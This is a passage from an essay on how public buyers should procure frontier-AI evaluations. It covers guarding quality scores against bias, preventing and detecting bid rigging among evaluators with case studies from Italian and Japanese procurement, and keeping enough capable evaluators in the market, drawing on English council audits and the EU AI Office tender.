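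In the tender, inflating a quality score by a few points can change the winner. At €15,000 a point, B leads A by €50,000, so an official who raises A's score from 90 to 94 gives A the contract. At €25,000 a point, A leads by €50,000, and adding three points to B's score gives B the contract.

Evidence supports the worry. Hyytinen and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Tran used the internal records of a bribe-paying firm in an Asian developing country. Tran found that compulsory auctions reduced corruption only when they were open to all and officials had little discretion over the winner. For *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2020), Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues used confidential records of corruption investigations in Italy. They linked procedures that gave officials more discretion to corruption only where the officials had invited too few bidders or used criteria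 other than the lowest price.

Discretion can also be useful. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works just above and below the value at which officials lost much of their freedom to choose whom to invite to bid. Officials with more freedom hired the same firms more often, but the results were no worse and may have been better. Officials may rehire a firm because they owe it a favour or because they have seen it do good work.

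For AI evaluation, cutting the weight on quality seems the wrong response to this risk in most cases. It would favour D, and the buyer might not discover the harm until a dangerous model was in use. Friendship also seems more likely than bribery to distort the marks, because the people qualified to mark a test plan have often worked with the people who wrote it. The buyer will usually do better to make the marks harder to distort. A buyer that can't do this, because it has one official and no outside help, has more reason to follow Burguet and Che's advice to rely more on price, preferably after a demanding trial that every bidder must pass.

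### Marking the bids

A buyer can remove the bidders' names before anyone marks the test plans and trial results. This takes little effort, but it won't always work, since an evaluator that describes its own well-known test software is easy to identify. The buyer can ask each marker afterwards to guess who wrote each plan. If most guess correctly, the marking wasn't blind and the buyer should rely more on the other safeguards. Different people should mark the experience of named staff, because that part can't be anonymous.

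The markers should also work separately and hand in their marks, with reasons, before they discuss the bids. Otherwise the most senior person in the room tends to set everyone's mark. With five markers, the buyer can use the middle mark instead of the average. Suppose five markers would honestly give a bid 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. If the first raises his mark to 100 to help a friend, the average rises from 80 to 84.4, enough to change the winner in the example above, while the middle mark rises only from 80 to 81.

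Five qualified markers with no ties to any bidder may be hard to find. A buyer could borrow some from a foreign government institute or a university, and pay them. It could also draw three at random from a longer list shortly before marking begins, so that bidders wouldn't know whom to approach.

A trial with planted faults reduces the need for judgement, because markers can simply count the faults each bidder found. But whoever planted the faults must keep them secret, because an official who leaks them to one bidder can help it more than a marker could by adding a few points to its score.

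Markers should finish and sign their quality marks before anyone opens the prices. This guards against unintended bias as well as deliberate manipulation, since markers who know a bid is cheap may look harder for reasons to like or distrust it. A minimum quality mark needs extra care because a biased marker can use it to eliminate a strong bid. If a bid falls just short, say within five marks, a second set of markers should mark it without knowing the first result.

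The Chinese rules contain safeguards that a buyer could copy at little cost. Companies that invite bids publicly must publish their detailed scoring standards beforehand and may not tailor conditions to a favoured firm. They must assess each bid separately, record the opinions of everyone who takes part and keep the documents for at least ten years. They must also announce the proposed winner and its fee, and the board's committee must be especially careful if that fee is far below the benchmark. The European Commission's proposal would add electronic declarations of integrity for high-risk procedures and the Commission's software for spotting suspicious links between companies and officials.

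After choosing a winner, the buyer should send each bidder its own marks, the markers' reasons and the winner's totals. An evaluator that lost by half a point has a strong motive to look for mistakes, and usually knows enough about the work to find them. The buyer should allow a couple of weeks for complaints before it signs the contract, because correcting the scores is much easier than replacing an evaluator that already has access to an unreleased model.

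## Preventing and detecting collusion among bidders

The award methods described so far all depend on evaluators competing. If evaluators agree in advance who will win a tender and at what price, they have formed a bidding ring, and the buyer will overpay even with an excellent scoring rule.

### How a ring holds together

Suppose a job would cost three evaluators €300,000, €350,000 and €400,000 to do (all figures invented). If they compete, the cheapest wins at about €350,000, because it only has to beat the second. But if they know the buyer can spend €600,000, they can agree that the first will bid €580,000 and the others €630,000 and €650,000. The two higher offers are cover bids, which are meant to lose and make the tender look competitive. The winner's profit rises from €50,000 to €280,000, and the buyer pays the extra €230,000.

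The second evaluator now has a good reason to cheat. It could bid €579,000, win the contract and keep €229,000. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014), in *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, describe several ways in which rings deal with this:

- The winner pays the losers, in cash or through subcontracts.
- The members hold a private auction among themselves for the right to submit the only serious bid, and share the proceeds.
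- They take turns to win, sometimes with a tally of who has won how much.
- They punish a cheat by competing fiercely in later tenders until the agreement recovers.

If the three evaluators share the €230,000 equally, each gets about €77,000 per tender. Cheating therefore gains the second evaluator €152,000 today but costs it €77,000 in every later tender. After two more tenders, it would have earned more if it had kept to the agreement. So a ring is harder to sustain when nobody knows whether there will be another tender.

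Payments between members also help a ring choose the member with the lowest costs as the winner. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) showed that a ring whose members can pay each other in effect holds its own auction for the contract. A ring that can't make payments can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid. The buyer then picks a winner at random, who may not have the lowest costs. Identical bids are also easy to spot, and Hendricks and colleagues report that they became much less common after US authorities prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

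If a tender has several lots, members of a bidding ring can divide them up without paying each other or taking turns winning. In AI evaluation, a ring could also agree on quality. A member could lose on purpose by submitting an unimpressive test plan at a normal price, or all the members could agree to offer no more than 10 million tokens per attempt.

### Could AI evaluators form one?

The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) are the main international advice to public buyers on collusion among bidders. They describe market conditions that make collusion easier, some of which exist in the market for AI evaluation.

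| Condition that helps a ring | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, perhaps only two or three for some tests |
| Regular, predictable tenders | Not yet, though annual audit duties could change this |
| Frequent contact between suppliers | Yes, through shared forums and former colleagues |
| Joint bids | Yes, and consortia in the EU's AI tender already overlap |
| Similar services | Only for reruns of fixed tests |
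| Few new entrants and little technical change | No, new groups keep appearing and methods date quickly |

New entrants are probably the best protection against collusion, because they can undercut a bidding ring's price. In a sealed-bid tender, outsiders also capture some of the ring's gains, because they can win at higher prices than usual without joining.

Differences in evaluators' skills offer less protection against collusion. They make it harder for bidders to agree on a fair split of a single contract, but easy to divide a whole market, with one evaluator taking biology and another cybersecurity.

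Nonprofit evaluators have no shareholders, but they may still have reasons to collude, such as wanting steady funding or believing that less competition would improve their work. In 1991 the US Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT for jointly setting students' financial aid. The universities, also nonprofits, argued that the arrangement helped poorer students.

None of this is evidence that AI evaluators are colluding. It suggests that a buyer should take precautions before regular tenders begin.

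### How the Big Four shared out an Italian tender

Accounting provides an unusually well-documented example. In March 2015 Consip, the Italian government's central purchasing body, sought firms to help public authorities audit EU co-financed programmes. The work was worth up to €66.5 million over five years. Consip split it into nine lots, seven for groups of regions and two for central government, and no bidder could win more than three. Quality counted for 70 points and price for 30.

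Deloitte estimated that the four largest accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had previously won about 95% of this market. *Servizi di supporto e assistenza tecnica alla PA nei programmi cofinanziati dall'UE* (2017), the full decision of Italy's competition authority (AGCM), reports that each network then made nearly the same technical offer in every lot it entered, but discounted the maximum price by either 30–32% or only 10–15%. No two networks offered their high discount in the same lot.

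| Network | Lots with its high discount | Lots won | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 9 | €7.7 million |
| EY | 3, 6, 7 | 7 | €8.6 million |
| Deloitte | 4, 8 | 4, 8 | €6.0 million |
| PwC | 5 | None | €1.5 million |

The Italian Competition Authority's English summary, *Consip call for tender* (2017), calls this "checkerboard" participation. If the networks had picked three, three, two and one of the nine lots at random, the chance of no overlap would have been about 1 in 450. But firms don't pick lots at random. Each network was stronger in some regions, and the three-lot limit gave them all a reason to concentrate on a few.

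Inspectors found better evidence in the firms' offices. In October 2014, before the tender opened, an EY partner wrote that he had met the other three networks at the auditors' trade association and that they had agreed to meet again once they knew more about the tender. He added that KPMG wanted to agree a course of action with EY first and then with the others. The networks met at Deloitte's offices that December, and all of them later confirmed discussing the tender.

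An EY spreadsheet assigned one of the four networks to every lot, under the headings "competence" and "interest". The "interest" column matched the eventual high discounts in six of the nine lots. EY said the spreadsheet was one of many simulations, based on where its rivals were already active.

The low discounts helped the ring because Consip's price formula favored discounts above the average. The biggest discount got 30 points, and any other discount above the average got at least 27. Suppose one member offers 32%, an outsider 42% and the other three members 12% each. The average is 22%, and the first member gets 28.5 points. If the other three had also offered 32%, the average would have been 34% and the first member would have got only 25.4 points. The 12% cover bids reduce the outsider's lead from 4.6 points to 1.5, similar to how a hopeless bid changed the winner in the earlier scoring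 example. An internal EY email included a similar calculation, in which a rival with a 40% discount led EY by only 2.97 points.

The plan only partly worked because Consip had let consultancies bid as well as audit firms. One of them, Lattanzio, offered large discounts, scored well on quality and won lots 2, 3 and 5. Another newcomer, IT Audit, won lot 6. A PwC partner complained by email that Lattanzio had upset "the balance".

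The Big Four won the other five lots for about €30.4 million, 31% below the maximum. At the 40% discounts that most outsiders offered, those lots would have cost about €4 million less, though some of the outsiders might have done less work for the money.

AGCM set each fine at 55% of the value of the lots that the network had won or was supposed to win, so PwC's fine covered a lot that it had lost. AGCM took 5% off the fines of every network except KPMG because of their programmes to prevent future violations. The fines came to €23.7 million in total.

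Deloitte's audit firm appealed. A regional court upheld the finding in 2018 but ordered AGCM to recalculate the fine, partly because the court didn't consider the agreement secret. Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2020), disagreed and restored the original fine. It explained that similar bids alone prove collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. But once there is evidence of contact, the firms have to give a lawful explanation for what they did.

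Deloitte argued that its bids reflected the features of each lot. The court replied that Deloitte had offered its high discount on lot 4 but not on lot 9, which was much larger. In Consip's next tender for similar services, the four networks offered much bigger discounts and their strong bids overlapped.

The case is a warning against relying on reputation to deter collusion, since these networks had thousands of other clients to lose. It also shows that collusion can work even when quality counts for 70% of a tender, if the colluding bidders expect similar quality scores.

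### A rule against reckless bids that created rings

Italy's average-bid auction was meant to stop contractors from winning with prices at which they couldn't do the work. It chose the winner in four steps:

1. Rank the discounts and set aside the top and bottom 10%.
2. Average the rest.
3. Average the remaining discounts that are above that first average.
4. Give the contract to the highest discount below the second average.

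In *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, Conley and Decarolis (2016) give the example of 50 firms that offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%. The two averages are 25.5% and 35.5%, so the firm offering 35% wins.

In theory, if each firm submits one bid and acts alone, all of them should offer no discount, and a lottery should pick the winner. But a group with several bids can move the averages. Suppose seven independent firms offer discounts of 10%, 11% and so on up to 16%, and a group of three offers 18%, 22% and 23%. The second average is 18.7%, so the group's 18% bid wins. If the group's other two members had each offered 12% instead, the second average would have been 15%, and an independent firm would have won with 14%.

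In 2008 a court found that eight bidding rings with 95 member firms had rigged Turin's roadworks auctions. Conley and Decarolis used 276 of these auctions to check two tests for collusion. One looks at whether suspected firms enter the same auctions more often than comparable firms do, and the other at whether their bids move the averages unusually far. The tests detected systematic coordination in seven of the eight rings. The members of the eighth had rarely coordinated their bids and received lighter sanctions.

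They then examined 802 average-bid auctions elsewhere in northern Italy and estimated that coordinating groups had affected at least 30% of them. Some of the firms were probably shells that existed only to submit extra bids.

The groups probably saved the buyers money. They competed with each other, and the average winning discount was 13%, whereas theory predicts zero when firms bid independently. But independent firms won less often, and discounts were larger in auctions that went to the lowest bidder, averaging 29% across 232 auctions.

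The Chinese formula for hiring auditors is open to the same kind of manipulation. With only five bidders, adding €100,000 to one cover bid raises the average bid by €20,000, whereas bidders can't change the buyer's own cost estimate.

### Statistical screens

A screen is a statistical test for patterns that competing firms would be unlikely to produce. In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Porter and Zona (1993) looked for cover bids, which are made-up bids meant to lose. They studied highway contracts on Long Island, New York, where a court had convicted one firm of bid rigging. Among firms outside the suspected ring, those with lower costs tended to bid less, as one would expect. Among the suspects, the order of the losing bids was unrelated to costs, presumably because they were cover bids. The test worked partly because Porter and Zona could compare the suspects with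 honest firms.

*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) examines rebidding in Japanese government construction auctions. The government keeps its maximum price secret, and if every bid is above it, the firms bid again. If two competing firms' first bids were almost equal, each should have about an even chance of being lower the second time. But the lowest bidder almost always stayed lowest, while the firms in second and third place often swapped. That makes sense if a bidding ring had already chosen the winner and the other firms were deliberately bidding above it.

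The data covered about 42,000 auctions worth some $40 billion. More than 1,000 firms bid in ways that were inconsistent with competition, and these firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total.

A third screen looks for a gap between the winning bid and the losing bids. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) reports that surprisingly few losing bids in Japan were just above the winning one. Suppose a firm whose costs are €450,000 keeps winning with bids of €500,000, and its rivals hardly ever bid below €515,000. It could have bid €510,000 and made a fifth more profit with little risk. A competing firm shouldn't keep passing up that money, but a ring may leave a gap to make sure that the right member wins. The paper shows that extreme versions of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know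 about each other.

Rotation is harder to interpret because a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to want the next one. In a separate working paper, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) dealt with this by comparing winners and losers whose bids were very close. These firms should have had similar costs and workloads, so a big difference in their recent wins is suspicious.

Such screens are of little use to a buyer with a handful of AI tenders. If three equally good evaluators compete honestly for six contracts, there is a 12% chance that each wins exactly two, so an even split does not prove collusion. In the Japanese rebidding test, the first-round leader would stay ahead in four out of four close cases about 6% of the time by chance. Getting below 5% takes five close cases, which would require about 50 tenders if one AI tender in ten produced a close rebid. AI tenders also differ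 more from each other than roadworks tenders do, and scoring on quality gives evaluators legitimate reasons to submit very different prices.

Public buyers could pool their records, including losing bids, to get more data. Meanwhile, each buyer can look for clues within a single tender, such as two bids with the same arithmetic mistake, a strong evaluator that submits a strangely weak plan, or a loser that later turns up as the winner's subcontractor. (Two bidders that used the same AI system to write their proposals might share phrases innocently.)

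A buyer who suspects collusion should report it to the competition authority rather than confront the bidders. In another study, Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention aimed at suspected bid riggers in Japan, the bids looked more competitive, but the firms seemed to have kept colluding and hidden the evidence. The older survey *Detecting Cartels* notes that economic analysis has rarely uncovered cartels, though it has helped to prosecute them.

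### Making a tender harder to rig

The buyer can do more about collusion in how it designs its tender than by analysing bids afterwards. But each precaution has drawbacks, and some are poorly suited to AI evaluation.

A ring of four evaluators can easily share four equal lots, but if there are only three, it has to find a way to compensate the member left out. The buyer should therefore avoid matching the number of lots to the number of likely bidders, and vary the size and timing of its tenders. Limits on how many lots one bidder can win also make sharing easier, because they give every member a reason to leave some lots to others. But larger lots exclude small evaluators, and dropping the limit may let one supplier win every lot. Small lots are probably worth the risk of collusion if evaluators outside the ring would otherwise not bid.

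**Secrecy about bidders.** The OECD checklist for tender design advises buyers not to reveal bidders' identities to each other. The buyer can consult evaluators one at a time rather than in a meeting, and take sealed bids instead of running an open auction, where colluding bidders can see when one of them breaks their agreement and respond at once. When Consip consulted the market before its tender, the Big Four compared their answers. Secrecy works less well in a field where everyone knows who can test for biological risks. It also makes it harder for small evaluators to find partners and for outsiders to notice favouritism. The buyer should keep names secret until bids are in, then publish the winner and its price.

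Each bidder should name its subcontractors in the bid and explain what they will do. The winner should also need the buyer's approval for any later subcontract with a losing bidder, since the subcontract could be a reward for deliberately losing. An automatic ban would be too strict, because the loser may be the only organisation with the right laboratory. Early disclosure is harder when a bidder doesn't know which specialists it needs until it has seen the model.

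Every bidder signs a **certificate of independent bidding**, which states that it set its own price and didn't discuss its bid with competitors, apart from any partners it names. A determined ring will sign anyway, but the false statement makes the ring easier to punish, and the certificate forces a senior person to ask questions. The certificate adds very little burden if the wording is clear. Vague wording could deter evaluators from harmless conversations about test methods, so the certificate should list the forbidden subjects, such as fees, token budgets offered in the bid and the decision whether to bid.

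**Leniency for informers.** Many competition authorities reduce or cancel the fine of the first member of a bidding ring to confess. This makes each member worry that another will confess first. The buyer doesn't control these programmes, but it can tell bidders about them along with the penalties for collusion. The drawback is that a guilty firm escapes some punishment. A buyer that automatically bans confessed colluders from future tenders would remove much of the incentive to confess, especially for an evaluator that depends on a few public contracts. In a field with three suppliers, banning every member of a ring might also leave nobody to do the work.

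### Lawful cooperation

A ban on all cooperation between evaluators would make their work worse. A joint bid helps the buyer if one evaluator can test only for biological risks and the other only for cyberattacks, but it removes a competitor if each could do the whole job alone. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors make roughly this distinction. The buyer can ask joint bidders to explain why they couldn't bid separately, and accept reasons such as a lack of staff or secure computing. If an organisation belongs to two rival consortia, the people who see one consortium's price shouldn't see the other's.

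Shared testing standards are usually fine too. Evaluators can publish a common way to report token budgets, compare methods for detecting sandbagging, or agree on the conditions for independent work, as the AI Evaluator Forum did with AEF-1. They must not agree on daily rates, discounts, who will bid for which lot, or which developer each will serve. If a meeting about standards turns to an upcoming tender, they should stop discussing it and record that they stopped.

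It is less clear whether evaluators may jointly refuse to work for developers that won't let them publish. A joint refusal could protect evaluators from pressure, but it could also count as a boycott, so they would need legal advice first. A legislature or government buyer can avoid the problem by requiring publication rights itself.

AI evaluators can't lawfully agree on a minimum fee among themselves, even to prevent a race to the bottom on price. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. A buyer can, however, set a floor price or a fixed fee for evaluators.

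## Keeping enough capable evaluators in the market

Even a well-designed tender fails if too few capable evaluators bid. The tender itself can cause the shortage, because losers may leave the field and winners may find they can't do the work for the price they offered. Something similar happened in the market for auditing English councils.

### How England ran short of council auditors

Until 2012 a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English councils, police forces and fire services, and its own staff carried out about 70% of the audits. The government decided in 2010 to abolish the Commission, which handed its audit work to private firms in 2012 and closed in 2015. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the councils' national association, then took over hiring auditors for councils that opted in, and nearly all of them did.

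Councils that joined this system couldn't choose their own auditors, which gave it the main protection against leniency that Gujarat lacked before the experiment. Its weakness was price, which PSAA weighted equally with quality in its 2017 tender. Standard fees then fell by 23%. Two earlier rounds of contracts had cut them by about 40% and 25%, so a fee of £100,000 in 2011 had become about £35,000 by 2018 (100,000 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.77). Five firms won contracts, and the largest two, Grant Thornton and EY, took about 70% of the work between them. KPMG, which had audited many councils until then, didn't win a contract.

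Audits then became later and later.

| Accounts for | Deadline for the audit | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 (last year of the old contracts) | July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022/23 | September 2023 | 1% |

*New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) gives that last figure as the background to the government's reforms. By September 2023, auditors had yet to issue 918 overdue opinions to councils and other local bodies, some on accounts several years old.

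### Were low fees to blame?

The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the drop from 87% to 57% came in the first year of the cheaper contracts, before the pandemic. In 2020, Sir Tony Redmond's review for the government concluded that fees were at least 25% too low for the work auditors had to do.

But auditors had other problems that year. A court ruling on public pensions forced many councils to revise their accounts only weeks before the July 2019 deadline. The construction company Carillion had collapsed in 2018, soon after a clean audit, and the regulator was telling auditors to check more, particularly the values that councils put on their buildings and pension debts. Some councils had borrowed to buy shopping centres and many had cut their finance staff, which made their accounts harder to audit. Audit firms also struggled to recruit people who knew local government. The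 pandemic followed, and in 2022 a dispute about how to account for roads and bridges delayed many more audits.

These problems are partly connected to the fees. A firm that bid in 2017 priced the audit as it was then. When the regulator asked for more work, the firm had to argue for extra money one council at a time. Nearly all councils moved to the cheaper contracts together, so there is no good comparison group, and nobody can say how much of the delay the low fees caused. But it seems likely that low fees left the firms unable to cope with the other problems.

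The audits were mostly late rather than careless. The regulator inspected auditors' work, so a firm that couldn't afford to do every audit properly had good reason to delay some. A buyer of AI evaluations that combines low fees with strict quality checks should therefore expect long waits and too few bids, even if the work it gets is good.

### Paying more, later

PSAA changed its approach in 2022. Quality now counted for 80% of a bid's score and price for 20%, although the award notice on the government site Find a Tender shows that the 80% included 5 points for "social value". Staffing and capacity were worth 20 points, as much as price. PSAA also offered contract lots of different sizes to suit smaller firms. Bidders could name up to four areas they least wanted to cover, and would get 30% more than their bid if they had to work there.

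The tender secured enough auditors for the accounts up to 2027/28. KPMG returned and two smaller firms, Azets and Bishop Fleming, joined, but Deloitte and BDO left. PSAA's *Procurement outcome 2022* forecasts a fee rise of around 150% and reports that suppliers were worried about recruitment, retention and the risk of trouble with the regulator.

Suppose a council paid £130,000 a year before the 2017 tender and £100,000 after it. It saved £150,000 over five years. If its fee then rose by 150% to £250,000, it was paying £120,000 a year more than before the tender, which cancelled the whole saving within 15 months. Some of the rise would have come anyway, because the audits involved more work by then.

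The higher fees didn't make audits punctual straight away, because firms need years to train people and the auditors still had old accounts to finish. The government eventually set "backstop" dates, starting with 13 December 2024 for all accounts up to 2022/23. An auditor who hadn't finished by the relevant date had to publish a disclaimer, stating that it couldn't give an opinion. According to the government's guide *Local audit reform*, this has cleared the backlog, but many late accounts received a disclaimer instead of an opinion. The National Audit Office has since declined for three years running to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector, because of the gaps in English councils' audits (Public Finance, *NAO disclaims Whole of Government Accounts opinion again because of local audit*, 2026).

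In June 2026, more than three years after the new contracts began, PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, told MPs that local audit was out of "intensive care" but still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

Butler also chairs the Local Audit Office, a new public body that Parliament created in April 2026 and the government launched around the start of December. It will appoint councils' auditors and oversee the quality of their work, taking on its powers in stages until April 2027. PSAA's staff should move there by then, according to PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The law also lets the office do audits itself, as long as independent inspectors check them (section headed *Scrutiny of Local Audit Office as audit provider*). England had a public audit workforce until 2012 and is now trying to rebuild a small one.

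A good reason not to rely entirely on private evaluators is that a government institute such as AISI can step in when none of them bids. The institute has to keep doing some evaluations in ordinary years, though, or its staff won't be able to do them in an emergency.

### How many people can evaluate frontier AI?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the field had a few hundred specialist staff. The number is probably somewhat higher now, but there doesn't seem to be a newer count. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) expects about 40 openings in 2027, budget permitting. New public posts like these don't necessarily add to the number of specialists, because many of the best candidates will already be working for evaluators.

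The total also hides shortages of particular skills. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If he is right, 20 extra cybersecurity testers won't make up for the lack of someone who understands how the developer trains its models.

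Few developers will have to get an audit at first, and ten is a reasonable number to plan for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly meet the Illinois law's computing and revenue thresholds, and Microsoft and Amazon probably do. Some Chinese companies might too, depending on how far the law reaches. The FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress would cover mostly the same companies.

Whether a few hundred people are enough for ten audits depends on how thorough the audits are and when they happen. A limited audit (AAL-1) might take six people two months, and a moderate one (AAL-2) might take twelve people six months, though these figures are guesses.

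| Type of audit | Staff needed if all ten start together | Staff needed if spread over the year |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 60 | 10 |
| AAL-2 | 120 | 60 |

If the field has 300 specialists and 200 of them work for governments, build new tests or have other commitments, 100 are left to do audits. They could easily do ten limited audits. They could also do ten moderate ones, but only if the developers don't all want them in the same half of the year.

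More organisations are willing to bid than you might expect from these numbers. In 2025 AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sought a partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. DSIT weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. It awarded the contract, worth up to £5 million, to the British arm of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. The notice gives no scores, so it's possible that only three or four of the 18 bidders could have done the job well.

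### The AI Office's six lots

The largest public purchase of AI evaluations in Europe so far shows how a buyer can divide up such work. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (a tender notice, despite the name) explains that the AI Office has the power to evaluate general-purpose models and wants contractors to help it assess their risks. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
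2. Cyberattacks
3. Loss of control
4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks

The sixth lot is for software and cloud support to run tests on AI agents. In each of the first five lots, the contractor holds workshops to model the risk, builds tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts public tests, writes a standard procedure, briefs the AI Office on new developments and carries out complex evaluations on request. How much of each task is required varies by lot.

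The price announced in advance was €9,080,000, but licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the actual call in July 2025, gives €9,330,000. Bidders had until 25 August, a little over six weeks that fell mostly in the summer holidays.

FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* adds that FAR.AI will also be a subcontractor on the fourth lot, doing red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, won the lot on sociotechnical risks. It is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit and several others until the end of 2028.

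These contracts are fairly small. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.56 million, or €520,000 a year for three years. Six organisations sharing one lot equally would each get about €87,000 a year, which might pay for one specialist. The real shares are surely unequal, but the contract will supplement most of these organisations' budgets without letting them grow much.

Some of the winners also work for other governments. According to SecureBio (2026), the EU contract is its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under a contract with DSIT, SaferAI has reviewed AISI's methods for assessing risk. This experience is useful, and governments can compare results more easily when they share evaluators. But if SecureBio's biology tests for the US and the EU have the same gap, both may miss the same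 danger.

### How many winners, and how big a share each

When each lot covers a whole type of risk, the buyer has only one contractor to deal with per lot, but small evaluators that are excellent at one task find it harder to bid. A team that builds good tests for dangerous biology but has never run a policy workshop has to find partners first, and six weeks isn't long for that. Separating tasks, as the AI Office did with its software lot, lets specialists bid alone, but the buyer then has to make the parts fit together.

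I would be wary of any single ideal lot size. A sensible mix is a few large lots for established evaluators and one or two that a team of five could manage. (A ring can exploit a predictable set of lots, so the number should vary between tenders.)

Choosing two winners costs more at first because one of them isn't the best bidder. Suppose a buyer spends €2 million a year on evaluations and would save €100,000 a year for three years by hiring only one evaluator. If the loser then closes down, the survivor can raise its price by 30% at the next tender, which costs the buyer €600,000 a year for another three years. The buyer saves €300,000 for certain but risks losing €1.8 million, so it should keep two suppliers if the loser has more than a one in six chance of closing. For an evaluator with few other customers, the chance could well be higher.

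A buyer should hire a second supplier only if it is good enough to do the work. If only one bidder passes the trial with planted faults, the buyer should hire that bidder alone and spend the money saved on finding or training another.

Limiting each supplier's share also protects the buyer if a supplier runs into trouble. Grant Thornton had about 40% of English council audits, so any delays at the firm would affect a large part of the country. The limits should count staff time rather than the number of lots a bidder leads, because an evaluator can lead one consortium and do half the work in another. The buyer can ask every bidder for a table of named people and the hours each has promised to every lot. It can then see before signing if a red-teamer has promised 80% of her time to each of two lots.

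### Contract length and changing prices

An evaluator that needs secure computers and five new employees may have to spend €300,000 before it starts. On a one-year contract, it has to recover all of that within the year. On a three-year contract, it has to recover only €100,000 a year, and it can offer its new staff more than a year's work. A guaranteed three-year term also reduces the pressure to please the client, as discussed under rotation.

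Contracts that are too long leave firms working at outdated prices. In England, firms were still auditing council accounts in 2022 at prices they had bid in 2017. Frontier AI changes much faster than council accounts, so a three-year contract with a yearly review of the work is probably about right. Five years would be too long for most kinds of evaluation.

The buyer should also stagger the end dates of its contracts. PSAA hired auditors for almost all councils at once, on five-year contracts, so a firm that lost in 2017 had no comparable chance until 2022 and little reason to keep its specialists. If the buyer awards a third of its work each year on three-year contracts, a firm that loses can bid again the next year.

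Contract prices also need to keep up with specialists' pay. Suppose specialists cost €1,000 a day when the contract starts and their pay rises by 15% a year. A fixed annual budget of €1 million buys 1,000 days of work in the first year but only 756 in the third. The evaluator then has to search less thoroughly, lose money or lose staff to a developer. The contract could instead adjust daily rates each year in line with a published index of technology salaries. Rates shouldn't be tied to the evaluator's own payroll, because it could then pass on any raise it chose to give.

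An index doesn't help when the amount of work grows, so the contract also needs to list events that reopen the price, such as a new legal requirement or a much more complicated model. PSAA's old contracts allowed extra fees for extra work, but agreeing on them took time. PSAA's *Procurement Strategy 2022* (2022) welcomed a rule change that let it include recurring extras in the standard fee earlier, to reduce these negotiations.

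### The cost of bidding

Evaluators have to recover the cost of every full proposal they write, including the ones that lose. If six equally good evaluators each spend €30,000 bidding on every €500,000 contract, each will win about one in six and must earn €180,000 from each win just to pay for its bids. A large consulting firm can absorb this, whereas a nonprofit of ten people may stop bidding.

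A two-stage tender costs bidders much less in total. If six evaluators each spend €30,000 on a full proposal, they spend €180,000 between them. If all six first spend €5,000 each on an outline, and only the best two spend another €25,000 each on full proposals, the total falls to €80,000. The buyer could also pay the two finalists' costs and accept a standard set of security and financial documents that evaluators prepare once and reuse.

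DSIT's competition with 18 bidders used something similar, called a dynamic purchasing system. This is a standing list that suppliers can join at any time once they pass basic checks. Public bodies then invite suppliers on the list to bid for particular jobs. Suppliers don't have to repeat the checks for every tender, but an evaluator that isn't on the list won't be invited. The buyer should therefore announce large contracts publicly a few weeks before inviting bids, to give newcomers time to join.

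### Paying newcomers to learn

A new evaluator often can't get work because it lacks the experience that work would give it. One solution is to let it work with an established evaluator. In 2022, PSAA wanted more than its five suppliers, and said that firms not yet registered to audit councils could work alongside registered firms. It wanted spare suppliers partly because an auditor sometimes already does business with a council and so can't audit it. AI evaluators will have this problem more often.

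The established partner may not want to train a future rival, so the buyer should also pay newcomers directly. In October 2024 the UK government hired a contractor to run a fund that paid outside groups to create new evaluations, under a contract worth up to £5.3 million (Contracts Finder, 2025). A buyer with €2 million a year could set aside €200,000 for the same purpose. It might pay four new teams €50,000 each to repeat an evaluation that an experienced team has already finished, without telling them the result. The buyer would then learn which teams are good before anyone had to depend on their answers.

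New garages in New York were especially quick to become lenient when they had rivals nearby, which is a reason for caution about new evaluators. But those garages needed drivers to choose them. A new evaluator that depends on an honest buyer has more to gain from finding problems, provided the buyer checks its work.

### Matching demand to the people available

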